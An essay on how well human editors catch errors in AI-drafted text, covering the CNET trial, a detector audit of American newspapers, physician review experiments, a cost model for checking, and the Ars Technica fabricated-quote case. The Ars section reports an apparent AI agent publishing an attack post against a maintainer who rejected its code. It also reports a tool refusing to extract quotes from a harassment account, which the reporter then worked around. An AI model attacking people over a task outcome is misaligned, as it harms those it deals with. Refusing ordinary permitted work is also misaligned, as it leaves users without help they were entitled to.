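# Human editorial review of text written by AI systems that cannot be inspected

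## Errors that reached readers at CNET and in American newspapers

In November 2022 CNET, an American technology news site, began publishing short personal finance articles that a text-generating tool had drafted and editors had revised. The trial ran for about two months and ended badly. It is a good case to study because CNET told readers what its editors had checked, and other reporters, then CNET itself, later reviewed the articles for errors the editors had missed.

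### The CNET trial

In a statement of 25 January 2023, CNET said the trial had produced 77 stories, about 1% of what the site published in the period. The tool was the company's own, not ChatGPT. An editor produced an outline, the tool wrote a draft, and editors then expanded and edited it. According to The Verge's *CNET pauses publishing AI-written stories after disclosure controversy* (2023), staff heard on a company call that editors could choose which websites the tool drew its data from and could mix its text with their own writing. An executive on the call declined to answer questions about the tool's training data.

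The articles explained topics such as compound interest and how to cash a check without a bank account. Their byline was "CNET Money Staff", and readers had to click on it to learn that automation was involved. Gael Breton, a marketing executive, drew attention to this on Twitter in January 2023, according to The Washington Post's *A news site used AI to write articles* (2023). In CNET's first statement in response, editor-in-chief Connie Guglielmo put the number of such articles at about 75 and said that an editor "with topical expertise" had reviewed, fact-checked and edited each one before publication.

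A few days after that promise, Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023) identified three false statements in an explainer on compound interest, one of the articles Guglielmo had held up as an example. CNET's staff found a fourth while writing the correction. The finished correction covered at least five errors by Gizmodo's count, because the first mistake recurred in a second worked example. CNET then added a notice to almost every article from the tool, telling readers that it was reviewing the article for accuracy, and its owner, Red Ventures, suspended the tool at CNET and two sister sites.

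CNET then audited the 77 stories, and 41 ended up with corrections, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* and The Verge's *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI-written stories*. CNET described a small number of the corrections as substantial and others as minor fixes to incomplete company names, transposed numbers or vague wording. In some correction notes, CNET said it had replaced phrases that were "not entirely original". In those cases, it conceded that either its plagiarism checker had missed sentences close to other people's or the editor had not used the checker properly.

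The figure of 41 out of 77 does not give the editors' catch rate, the share of the errors in a draft that a reviewer finds before publication, because CNET never reported how many errors its editors had removed. They may have caught most of them. CNET also did not report a similar audit of its human-written explainers, so it is unknown how many of those would have needed a correction under the same scrutiny. The audit is still rather damning, because it shows that CNET published an assurance of expert fact-checking with an article on elementary finance that contained at least five errors.

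Explanations for why the editors missed the errors are conjecture. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Post that if editors had checked the stories, this was "primarily an editorial failure". He wondered whether the tool's authoritative tone had made them less careful. Futurism compared the editors to safety drivers in self-driving cars, who lose focus when they have nothing to do. Both are describing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount signs that it is wrong. Futurism also pictured editors facing a deluge of synthetic text, but that fits less well with CNET's output of 77 short pieces between November and mid-January, or one or two per working day. CNET did not say how many editors shared the work or how long they had for each piece.

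The kind of automation also affects how easily an editor can check the text. The Associated Press had produced corporate earnings stories by machine since 2014, but its system, as the Post described it, inserts new figures into pre-formatted text. An editor can check such a template once and afterwards check mainly the figures. CNET's tool composed new sentences every time, so any sentence could be wrong in a new way, and the editor had no author to ask where a claim came from. In Axios' *Newsrooms reckon with AI following CNET saga* (2023), Bernard, a specialist at the International News Media Association, called the ability to audit how such a system had produced its output "very thin".

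### What would have caught the $10,300

The sentence that made the case famous told readers that $10,000 in a savings account at 3%, compounding annually, would *earn* them $10,300 by the end of the first year. The standard formula for a balance with compound interest is

balance = P × (1 + r/n)^(n × t)

where P is the deposit, r the yearly rate, n the number of times a year that the bank adds interest, and t the number of years. With P = 10,000, r = 0.03, n = 1 and t = 1, the balance is 10,000 × 1.03 = $10,300. What the saver earns is the balance less the deposit: 10,300 − 10,000 = $300.

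The $10,300 is the correct balance, but the sentence presents it as the amount earned, which makes the error hard for a reviewer to catch. A copy-editor checking language and clarity would find nothing wrong. An editor who reruns the formula, uses an online calculator or finds the same example in a textbook will get $10,300 and approve the number. The error shows only when someone asks what the $10,300 refers to, or notices that an account paying 3% has apparently returned 103%. Either check takes a few seconds and no special training, but the editor has to consider whether what the sentence says is true.

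Catching the other mistakes in the article required different checks. The tool wrote that a borrower with a $25,000 car loan at 4% pays a flat $1,000 a year in interest. The arithmetic is again right, since 4% of $25,000 is $1,000, but the borrower owes interest only on the remaining balance, which shrinks with each payment. Over five years of equal monthly payments, for example, the interest comes to about $916 in the first year and about $2,625 in total, compared with $5,000 at a flat $1,000 a year. An editor could catch this error by knowing how car loans work or by using a loan calculator, but not by rereading the article.

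The article also stated that a one-year certificate of deposit (a savings product that locks the money in for a term) compounds only once, at maturity. Futurism refuted this by looking up two banks and finding one certificate that compounded daily and another that compounded monthly. This kind of fact-checking, which compares a statement with evidence outside the text, would have worked equally well before publication.

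CNET had said that its reviewers were experts in the subject. If so, they probably missed the errors mainly because they didn't check each sentence against what they knew, which is slow work on a text that reads smoothly and covers familiar ground.

CNET's later changes dealt more with the tool's sources than with how editors read its drafts. CNET (2023) published an AI policy in June of that year and updated it in July 2024. The policy ruled out stories written entirely by AI and required a disclosure in a secondary byline at the top of the page. Any generated content was to come from CNET's own data or earlier work, or else an editor would carefully check it and its sources. In the policy's example, a guide to internet providers in Bismarck, North Dakota, the tool gathered speeds and prices from a proprietary database, and a staff writer checked the draft and added to it. A checker can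 compare such a draft line by line with a known record, which is an improvement on checking claims about finance without one. That comparison would catch a wrong price, but it might well have missed the $10,300 error, in which a correct figure was given a false description. By July 2024 CNET was not actively publishing new articles under the tool's byline. It had also updated the old ones, as Roush (2023) noted in *CNET overhauls AI policy and updates past stories*, drawing on The Verge's reporting.

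### An audit of 186,000 newspaper articles

One site's trial is weak evidence of how often machine-written errors get into print. Gannett, a newspaper chain, paused its own experiment in 2023 after major errors in high-school sports reports, and other cases have followed. CNN quoted Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, as calling the really egregious cases "few and far between". But known cases are a poor guide to frequency, because they include only the errors that someone noticed.

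In October 2025, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues tried to estimate how often newspapers publish AI-written text by running a large sample of articles through a detector. For their paper, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, they collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers had put online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. They took them mostly from the papers' RSS feeds, up to 50 recent articles per paper about twice a week. They also collected 44,803 opinion pieces from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, going back to August 2022.

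The detector was Pangram, a commercial product that estimates whether a language model (a system that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a word) produced a given text. Pangram cuts an article into segments, scores each one, and labels the whole article human-written, AI-generated, or mixed, where some segments look human and others do not. Two of the audit's authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, also wrote the technical report that introduced Pangram, and the company appears among the authors' affiliations, which is a reason to look carefully at the error rates.

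Pangram labelled about 9% of the articles as AI-generated (5.2%) or mixed (about 4%). The overall figure hides big differences:

- Papers with a circulation above 100,000 had 1.7% of their articles flagged, smaller papers 9.3%. The smaller papers' average owes a lot to a minority of heavy users; the median small paper had just under 3%.
- Weather articles scored highest by topic, followed by science and technology, then health. Crime and war scored low.
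- In languages other than English, mostly Spanish, the share was 31%, against 8% in English.
- At the three national papers, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in the summer of 2025 and 0.7% of other articles. Guest contributors accounted for most of the flagged opinion writers.

Readers would seldom have known about any use of AI. The researchers checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, for disclosure. In 193 of them (96.5%) the author gave none, and in 188 (94%) the publisher gave none. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 permitted its use, and two prohibited it.

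The audit reports several estimates of Pangram's false-positive rate, the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly marks as machine-written. Pangram's own figure for news is 0.001%, and an independent evaluation by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found 0.08%. The most persuasive check is the audit's own. Of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when ChatGPT was at most days old, Pangram flagged five, or 0.10%. At that rate, about 170 of the 17,059 flagged articles in the newspaper sample would be false flags, too few to be a concern.

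In a separate, earlier test by some of the same researchers, the standard version of Pangram wrongly flagged three of 150 human-written articles from national publications, or 2%. Three articles are too few to give a reliable rate, but if 2% did hold for local newspapers, roughly 3,500 of the flags would be false, about a fifth of the total. The finding that machine-written text is common in newspapers would still hold. An accusation against any single article might be wrong, however, and the researchers say nobody should treat their results as one.

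The researchers also ran 1,000 of the articles through GPTZero, which agreed with Pangram on 490 of the 500 that Pangram had labelled human but only 392 of the 500 it had labelled AI-generated. They attributed the gap to the two products' different handling of mixed text, which is slightly odd because they had counted GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts as agreement. GPTZero may miss more AI-generated text, as it did in the earlier test. The earlier work of ten reporters whom Pangram flagged repeatedly in 2025 also supports its verdicts. Pangram flagged almost nothing that they had published before ChatGPT, but 40% of what they published in 2025. If it were merely reacting to their style, it should have flagged the older articles too.

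#### The comparison of 41% with 5%

As part of the audit, the researchers checked by hand 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim, meaning a statement that the facts or the sources do not support, in 41 of the first group and five of the second. Typical examples were misdated events, wrong statistics and invented quotations. One flagged article gave the share of American women on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, as 52%, when the true figure was 19%. Another, a newspaper's history of itself, said the paper printed five days a week, when it printed twice a week.

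The gap is too wide to be due to chance, but its cause is much less clear. With 100 articles in each group, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 32% to 51% for the flagged articles and from about 2% to 11% for the others.

The researchers took the result to mean that human revision had not corrected the machine's errors. This is true in the narrow sense that the errors were published, but the researchers could not see what had happened in the newsrooms. A flagged article with a false statistic may have gone online without anyone reading it, or an editor may have removed six other false statistics and missed the seventh. The published article would look the same in either case, but the first problem calls for hiring a reviewer and the second for changing how the reviewer works. The newspaper that got its own printing schedule wrong made an error that practically anyone on the staff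 could have caught, which suggests that the article was either not reviewed or only glanced at, but doesn't show which.

The two groups may also differ in ways unrelated to AI use. Flagged articles come disproportionately from small papers and from topics such as health and science, which contain many checkable figures. A small paper with one overworked editor might publish more false claims regardless of how the drafts are written. Separating these effects would require comparing flagged and unflagged articles from the same papers on the same topics, and a hand check of 200 articles is too small for that.

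The comparison also left out mixed articles, which make up over 40% of all the flags. One might expect this group to include articles that reporters heavily rewrote from a machine's draft, or wrote themselves and had a model polish. If human revision does reduce errors, the reduction should appear in these articles, which the 41% figure doesn't cover.

### Telling who wrote it, and telling whether it is true

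Some people can also detect machine-written text. In the earlier test, reported in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine freelancers to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words and say whether a person or a model had written each one. The human articles came from eight American publications, including the Associated Press and the New York Times. For each human article, the researchers had a model write a counterpart with the same title and subtitle and about the same length. The test had five rounds of 60 articles, half written by people and half by models.

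Four of the nine readers seldom or never used language models for writing. In the first round they recognised 57% of the machine-written articles and mistook about half of the human-written ones for machine-written, which is close to chance. They still rated their certainty at 4 out of 5 on average. The other five, who used such models constantly for writing and editing, recognised 93% in that round and very rarely mistook human articles for machine-written ones. These five took part in all the later rounds, and their majority verdict was wrong on one article out of 300.

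The experienced readers looked for stylistic habits such as words that models overuse, like "crucial" and "testament", formulaic structure, and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that human reporters repeat "says" while models use synonyms. The inexperienced readers mistook unusual words and neutral prose for signs of a machine, and the second mistake matters in newsrooms because neutral prose is their house style.

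The score of 299 out of 300 belongs to a panel of five, however, and few newsrooms could convene five such people for every article. Individually, the experts were less reliable. One recognised only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI model released during the study, and none once the researchers had instructed the model to make its text sound more human. Another mistook 30% of the human-written articles for AI text in one round. The group was also small and not randomly chosen, because the researchers found one outstanding reader and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. The models in the test date from 2024, and text from newer ones may lack some of the patterns that the experts recognised.

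People who know the beat show the same skill outside the laboratory. In 2024 CJ Baker, a reporter at the Powell Tribune in Wyoming, noticed that quotations in a competing paper, the Cody Enterprise, seemed slightly off and that some of its phrases were almost robotic. He first questioned whether the governor or a local prosecutor would say such things, and then became suspicious of the style. Fortune (2024) reported that a Cody Enterprise reporter had been using generative AI to help write his stories. The paper's editor and publisher apologised.

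Detectors and practised readers can therefore give an editor decent evidence about how a text was written, which is useful when a freelancer or guest columnist submits copy without saying how they wrote it. They give weaker evidence about what a named person did. The audit found an article that Pangram judged human-written but that contained a machine-sounding quotation, probably because the source had sent the reporter a prepared statement. A "mixed" label may mean anything from a tidied paragraph to a largely generated story.

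Detecting that a machine wrote an article does not establish whether the article is accurate. A detector would have shown CNET's editors only that a machine had drafted the compound-interest article, which they already knew. In the hand-checked sample, 41 of the 100 articles labelled AI-generated contained a hallucinated claim, as did five of the 100 labelled human-written. If those rates held across all the newspapers in the audit, about 4,000 articles labelled AI-generated would contain a false claim, and so would about 8,500 of those labelled human-written, because there are so many more of them. The second figure is uncertain, since the true rate could be as low as two in 100, which would make the totals roughly equal. In either case, an editor who checked only the flagged articles would be checking those most likely to contain false claims, but would miss about half or more of all the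 articles that contained them.

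## Experiments on how many errors reviewers catch

CNET's audit and the study of American newspapers left the editors' catch rate unknown. To measure it in an experiment, researchers put known mistakes into drafts, give the drafts to reviewers, and count the mistakes that remain after review. Doctors now do a task much like the editor's when they check and send replies that a language model has drafted.

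### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

In an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues simulated the inbox of a patient portal, the website where patients message their doctors. The participants were 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites of a hospital system in the Baltimore-Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained an error. Some of these errors were false statements, and the others were omissions that could harm the patient.

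Most of the errors got through. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with them, which means a catch rate of 25% to 35%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives a matching figure for the physicians, about a quarter to a third for both false statements and omissions. A physician who noticed a problem but fixed it badly counts as a miss here, which is reasonable because the patient would still have received a bad reply.

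For each faulty draft, seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent it without changing a word. Another four to eight edited the draft but left the error in. This is a problem for any publisher that treats an edit history as proof of checking, because the edits may have improved a document's tone without correcting its facts.

How much people edit also depends on things other than errors. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which researchers edited abstracts for a mock conference. When they weren't told the source, they made fewer changes to machine-written abstracts than to human-written ones, often because they found them more readable. The difference largely disappeared when they knew the source. The trial measured editing, not error-catching, so the lighter editing may just mean that the machine-written prose needed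 less work. But if readable prose leads people to edit less, it may do so even when the prose is inaccurate.

Of the 20 physicians, 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload and 75% found them safe, so asking staff whether the tool was safe would evidently not have revealed the problem.

The sample is small, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Five catches out of 20 are compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 47%, and seven out of 20 with a rate between about 18% and 57%. The physicians also all saw the same four errors, and other errors might have been easier or harder to spot. The study is good evidence that competent professionals reading short texts in their own field can miss most of the serious errors, but it doesn't establish whether a newsroom's editors would catch 20% or 50%.

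### Other medical reviewers

Fox and colleagues' paper is mainly about software that checks clinical notes, but in an appendix they collect the published human results that they could find. Three of these bear on the same question:

- On MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts that each contain either no error or exactly one wrong statement, two physicians judged correctly whether there was an error in 81% and 69% of cases.
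- Clinicians who read a text with the source document beside it found 50.4% of the omissions in a study by Bedi and colleagues.
- Twelve radiologists who looked for missing words in a study by Shen and colleagues found between 42% and 92% of them, with an average of 61.8%.

The MEDEC percentages aren't catch rates, because they also count error-free texts that reviewers correctly passed. The other two results are higher than the portal physicians' 25% to 35% because those reviewers had more help finding the errors. Bedi's clinicians had the source in front of them, though Fox and colleagues regard even their 50.4% as an optimistic upper bound. In the radiologists' task, the surrounding words revealed the gap. If one radiologist finds 42% of the errors and another finds 92%, the effect of a policy that "a person checks the text" depends heavily on who does the checking.

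Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. In one study in the same appendix, ten outside clinicians judged whether faults flagged by software were genuine, and they agreed only modestly (0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). In another, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. Without planted errors, there is no way to tell whether the clinicians missed many errors or the software flagged too much.

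### Two television journalists

The evidence from journalism is thinner. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025) studied people turning written news stories into short social media videos with ReelFramer, which uses GPT-4 to suggest characters and write a script. Most of the work took place in a student newsroom, but the researchers also recruited professionals. Twelve filled in the questionnaire, four came to at least one training session, and two, both from local American television stations, made three videos each.

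A researcher acting as editor then reviewed the six videos and judged whether each fault came from the tool or from the journalist. She counted six major faults, four of them from the tool, and eight minor ones, five of them from the tool. The two journalists had accepted all nine of the tool's faults and spoken the lines on camera. One script contained the question "How about I come and start training my own railings?" When the editor asked whether this was a local expression, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

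Four of the six major faults that remained after editing came from the tool. That share is not a miss rate, although it is close to the physicians' miss rate. The two journalists said they had rewritten about half of each script, so they may have removed dozens of faults that nobody counted. The four faults were also of a different kind from those in the medical study. None was a false statement. Two were empty dialogue, one was excessive length, and one was an omission, in that the script had too few facts.

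Wang and colleagues suggest that the experienced journalists deferred to the tool because they knew news but not this style of video, and so treated the tool as the expert on it. If they are right, the same automation bias is likely wherever a newsroom uses a model for work its own staff don't know well. The deference faded quickly. Each of the two journalists had to reshoot one video completely, but after the editor's criticism, neither journalist's third video needed any changes. This is encouraging, but two people are too few to generalize from. The five students, who made 26 videos between them, needed longer. The editor traced 11 of the 15 major faults in their videos to the tool.

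### Whether a reader can find what is missing

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that lawyers cannot find omissions in a draft just by reading it, however carefully. A lawyer can look up a citation and discover that the case doesn't exist. But if the draft leaves out a binding decision, nothing in the text shows that it is missing, and the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research that the tool was supposed to do. Williams concludes that reading the output cannot satisfy a lawyer's duty of review "even in principle".

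The physicians' result is hard to reconcile with this. If omissions were invisible to readers, the physicians should have caught almost none, yet they caught them about as often as false statements. The comparison rests on only four errors, with at most three of either kind, which is too few to conclude that omissions are exactly as easy to find. Still, the physicians caught omissions at least a quarter of the time, well above zero.

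I think the explanation is that the physicians had the patient's message, which showed what the patient wanted to know, and knew from their training what a safe answer contains. To take an invented example, if a patient describes chest pain and the reply doesn't mention when to call an ambulance, a doctor can notice the gap because the doctor already knows the reply should include it. Williams's lawyer is looking for a decision that he or she may never have heard of. A reviewer's ability to find an omission depends on knowing, or having at hand, what ought to be there.

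Some omissions also leave traces in the text. When Fox and colleagues built their test set, they tried 126 times to remove a fact completely from a clinical note. Of these attempts, 55 failed their checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A careful reader may notice the unnatural notes. It is worse when the main statement of a fact disappears but a passing reference to it remains, because the note still reads naturally. No published study has measured how often people notice this kind of omission.

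A model might draft a news story about a criminal charge from a police statement. An experienced editor will see at once if the accused person's response is missing, because stories of this type always need one, so Williams's claim is wrong about this omission. If the draft has dropped one of two dates, the editor won't notice without opening the police statement. The claim is too strong here, because reading a statement is much less work than reporting the story from scratch. The claim is right if the police themselves left out that a court had thrown out a similar charge last year, because finding that omission takes reporting, not just comparing the draft with the statement.

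Omissions are also hard to judge because writers are supposed to leave some things out. Fox and colleagues had models compare 98 notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the same consultations, and every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that the models judged material. In the larger of the two collections, missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies. Some of those were surely real failures, but a good note is shorter than the conversation, just as a good news story is shorter than its source material. A checker looking for omissions therefore needs some view of which facts the text *must* contain, which the source document alone doesn't provide.

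Omissions may be findable in principle, but the physicians missed most of them in an ordinary read-through. The automated checkers that Fox and colleagues tested also had trouble with omissions, performing close to chance on them, though they were mostly good at detecting false additions.

### When a check pays for itself

Checking an AI draft can take more time than the tool saves, even before counting the errors that reach readers. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports research suggesting that physicians may spend longer correcting AI-drafted replies than they would need to write their own.

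In *Counting the Bandages*, the independent researcher Lijo (2026) objects to measuring only the minutes that a tool saves its user. By that measure, an analyst who glances at a draft for six minutes does better than one who spends 34 minutes and corrects two wrong figures, because the time someone later spends dealing with the wrong figures is left out. Lijo therefore proposes a model that counts the later consequences of an error in minutes, the same unit as the checking.

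In the simplest version the reviewer checks either everything or nothing. Say a full check takes V minutes, a share q of drafts contain an error, and an error that escapes costs c minutes to put right. Without a check, the expected cost per draft is q × c. If the check finds every error, and repairs cost next to nothing, it pays whenever

V < q × c, or equivalently q > V / c.

Lijo's example is a one-page brief with nine figures from company accounts. Looking up each figure takes three minutes, so a full check takes 27 minutes. An error that gets through loses ten hours, or 600 minutes. Checking every figure therefore saves time only if the drafting tool gets more than 27 / 600 = 4.5% of its briefs wrong.

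It is optimistic to assume that a full check finds every error, given how the physicians did. If the same 27 minutes found only 30% of the errors, the check would save 0.3 × q × 600 minutes on average, which is more than the check takes only when q exceeds 27 / 180 = 15%. A check this unreliable is therefore worth doing only for a fairly unreliable tool, and it would still miss 70% of the errors.

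The break-even error rate also depends on how serious the error is. If the error is a wrong museum opening time that takes half an hour to fix, a 27-minute check is worthwhile only when at least 90% of drafts are wrong. If it is a false accusation that takes editors and lawyers 200 hours to deal with, the threshold falls to about 0.2%. This is a reason to check quotations and allegations first. Lijo acknowledges a weakness in the model, which is that the harm from a missed error often falls on someone other than the worker. A publisher that counts only its own losses will leave out the harm to a reader who acted on a wrong dose or a person it falsely accused.

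A fuller version of the model lets the reviewer stop at any point. It assumes that the chance of having found an error rises quickly at first and then flattens out:

chance of finding it within V minutes = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time a reviewer takes to find an error when the draft contains one. Each further minute of checking saves less time on average than the one before, so the reviewer should stop when the next minute would save less than a minute on average. If repairing a detected error takes time R, this happens when the probability that the draft still contains an undetected error falls to κ / (c − R). With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, this is 5 / 590, or about 0.85%.

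If a tool gets 10% of drafts wrong, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft, and 0.85% of drafts will still go out with an error. If the tool gets only 2% wrong, the reviewer should spend about four minutes on each, and 0.85% will still go out with an error. A more accurate tool therefore saves review time but doesn't reduce published errors, at least until it is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile. Lowering κ, which means making errors quicker to find, does reduce published errors, and much of the work on checking aids aims to do this.

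Lijo tested what happens when a reviewer is wrong about a tool's error rate. His reviewers were AI systems, and he says the results tell us nothing directly about people. He had a model check briefs against company filings, and 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the model was told the true rate, it always did some checking and let no wrong figure through. When it was told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. This last result is the least likely to carry over to human reviewers, who can look directly at an error and miss it.

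The practical difficulty for a publisher is finding out a tool's error rate at all. Lijo calculates that an editor who wants to be 95% sure that a tool makes errors in fewer than 4.5% of drafts needs to check about 67 drafts of the same kind in full and find no errors. For a threshold of 0.85%, the number is 352. A vendor's benchmark score can't replace these checks because it doesn't measure the tool's error rate on that type of story.

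### Why rare errors are harder to find

Lijo's formula assumes that the reviewer looks just as hard whether errors are common or rare, but people don't seem to work that way. Psychologists have studied vigilance since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer moving round a dial and report the occasional double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Vigilance research also covers the low-prevalence effect, described by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, in which people searching for an object miss it more often when it seldom appears. Lijo says his own experiment could not test this effect.

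Part of the reason is that people adapt sensibly to what they usually find. Someone who has searched a hundred bags without finding a knife learns to expect none, and gives up each search a little earlier. They also start to judge doubtful shapes harmless, because all the earlier ones were. Both habits save time on nearly every bag, but lead the searcher to miss the rare knife.

Experience would train an editor of machine drafts in a similar way. Suppose an editor checks ten drafts a day, 2% of them contain a serious error, and the editor catches 30% of those. A serious error will appear about once a week, and the editor will catch one about every 17 working days. The editor will hear about few of the missed errors, because most readers don't write in, so the tool will seem more reliable than it is.

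In the physicians' study, four of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty, which is a high proportion. If the low-prevalence effect applies to reading, reviewers who find an error in one draft out of 50 should catch a smaller share of errors than the physicians did. This is an inference from the classic experiments, which used dials and pictures, and following an argument through a text differs from scanning a picture for a shape.

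A more accurate tool isn't necessarily worse for readers. If the error rate falls from 22% to 2%, fewer errors reach print even if the editor catches none. But the review becomes less valuable, and a publisher may keep counting it as a safeguard long after it has stopped catching much. This is a problem where a single missed error can do serious harm, as an invented quotation can.

### What carries over to newsrooms

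Editors might catch fewer errors than the physicians did. The physicians read short messages about subjects they had trained in for years, whereas a general news editor may handle a court case, a football match and a school budget in one morning, often without expert knowledge of any of them. But editors might also catch more, because they check other people's copy for a living, while for a doctor it is a side task. The physicians also may not have done their best work in a simulation, where no real patient was waiting for a reply. There are no data on which of these differences has the larger effect.

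The finding most likely to generalize is that a professional can read, edit and approve a fluent draft and still leave a serious error in it. This doesn't depend on medical knowledge, and the two television journalists did something similar with faults of style. The percentages shouldn't be generalized.

None of the experiments above properly tested working news editors. The two television journalists were working professionals, but nobody planted errors in their scripts, and the human results that Fox and colleagues collected are all medical. A proper test with news editors would settle more than further argument about doctors. Williams reports a similar gap in law, where studies have measured how often particular AI tools fail but not how likely a lawyer is to catch the failure.

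A newsroom could run the test fairly cheaply. It would put known errors into drafts that will never be published, mix these with ordinary drafts, and check which errors the reviewers correct. The errors should include omissions as well as false statements, and the faulty drafts should be rare enough to resemble normal work. If reviewers caught 30% of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate would probably be between roughly 19% and 44%. That range is wide, but the editor in charge could still conclude that the desk was probably missing most errors.

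## Invented quotations at Ars Technica and in a reviewed book

Anyone can detect an invented quotation by checking whether the source contains those words, whereas finding the planted errors in the physicians' study took medical knowledge. Experienced writers still repeatedly published invented quotations in 2026, including a reporter who covered AI and the author of a book about AI and truth.

### A paraphrase between quotation marks

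On Friday 13 February 2026, Ars Technica, a technology news site owned by Condé Nast, published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a plotting library for the programming language Python. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from what appeared to be an AI agent, a language model set up to carry out tasks online. A blog post attacking him then appeared under the agent's name, and he described the episode on his own blog. The Ars article, by senior AI reporter Benj Edwards and senior gaming editor Kyle Orland, cited Shambaugh's blog and quoted sentences that weren't in it.

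Two days later Edwards explained what had happened in a statement, which appears in full in Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*. He had COVID and was working from bed with a fever, on very little sleep. His account has five steps, and from the third on there was a false quotation to catch:

1. Edwards had a draft from Thursday and wanted to add material from Shambaugh's new post. He could have copied the sentences out himself. The post was only a couple of pages long and in plain English, as Aftermath pointed out.
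2. He instead tried an experimental tool, built on the coding assistant Claude Code, to extract verbatim passages for his outline. It would not process the post, he said, because of content restrictions on descriptions of harassment. He could still have gone back to the post and copied from it.
3. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why the tool had failed, and "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version" of Shambaugh's words. With the original and the paraphrase in the same chat, he was better placed than anyone afterwards to notice the difference.
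4. The paraphrase went into his outline notes and from there into the draft as direct quotation, and he didn't check it against the blog. Orland could have done so at this point, but Edwards said his co-author had trusted him to provide accurate quotes.
5. Ars published the article. Any editor who handled it could have opened the blog, since the article linked to it. Editor-in-chief Ken Fisher later gave no detail about how the quotations had escaped fact-checking, as Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* complained.

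Readers and Shambaugh then compared the quotations with his blog, which nobody at Ars had done. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh wrote that Ars had never contacted him and that the quotations "were not written by me, never existed". He asked for a correction and an explanation. 404 Media independently checked one sentence for *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The Ars article had quoted Shambaugh as writing that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace", but his blog contains no such sentence. Searching the blog for a few of those words in a browser would have shown this in seconds.

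Shambaugh had a different theory. He had set up his blog to block AI scrapers, so he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and generated plausible quotations instead. Edwards's account is more worrying for anyone who uses a model to extract quotations, because he said he had given ChatGPT the full text and still got words that weren't in it. However, he had a fever at the time, so his recollection may be unreliable.

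Ars took the article down later that Friday, according to 404 Media. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal to the Sunday, when Fisher's editor's note appeared, but Edwards also said he had asked his boss to pull the piece because he was too ill to fix it on Friday. In the note, Fisher called the fabricated quotations a serious failure of the site's standards, apologised to Shambaugh, and said a review of recent work had found no further problems. On 27 February the site's creative director, Aurich Lawson, told readers that Ars had finished its review and would publish a guide to its use of AI. A day later, Edwards's biography on the site was in the past tense. Dupré confirmed in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Ars had dismissed him.

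Ars already had a policy that allowed AI-generated material only if it was clearly labeled and used for demonstration, and Fisher said the article had broken this rule. But such a rule works only if the writer knows which words a model produced. Edwards thought he had Shambaugh's own words, and maintained that he and Orland had written the article themselves. Orland said he had always followed the rule "to the best of my knowledge at the time a story is published". A co-author can promise little more, since neither Orland nor an editor could tell from the draft that ChatGPT had been involved.

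A rule that someone must open the source of every quotation doesn't depend on that knowledge. It would have caught the error whether the words came from ChatGPT, a bad memory or muddled notes. Pixel Envy similarly concluded that publications need to confirm the reporting whatever tools the writer used, because a ban on language models, the obvious remedy, will be hard to maintain as even spelling and grammar checkers come to rely on them.

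### More than 4,000 tracked changes

Illness and haste explain a good deal of what happened at Ars, but much less of what happened with *The Future of Truth*, a book on AI. Steven Rosenbaum, who runs a media non-profit, worked on it for four years. An imprint of BenBella Books published it in May 2026, and Simon and Schuster distributed it.

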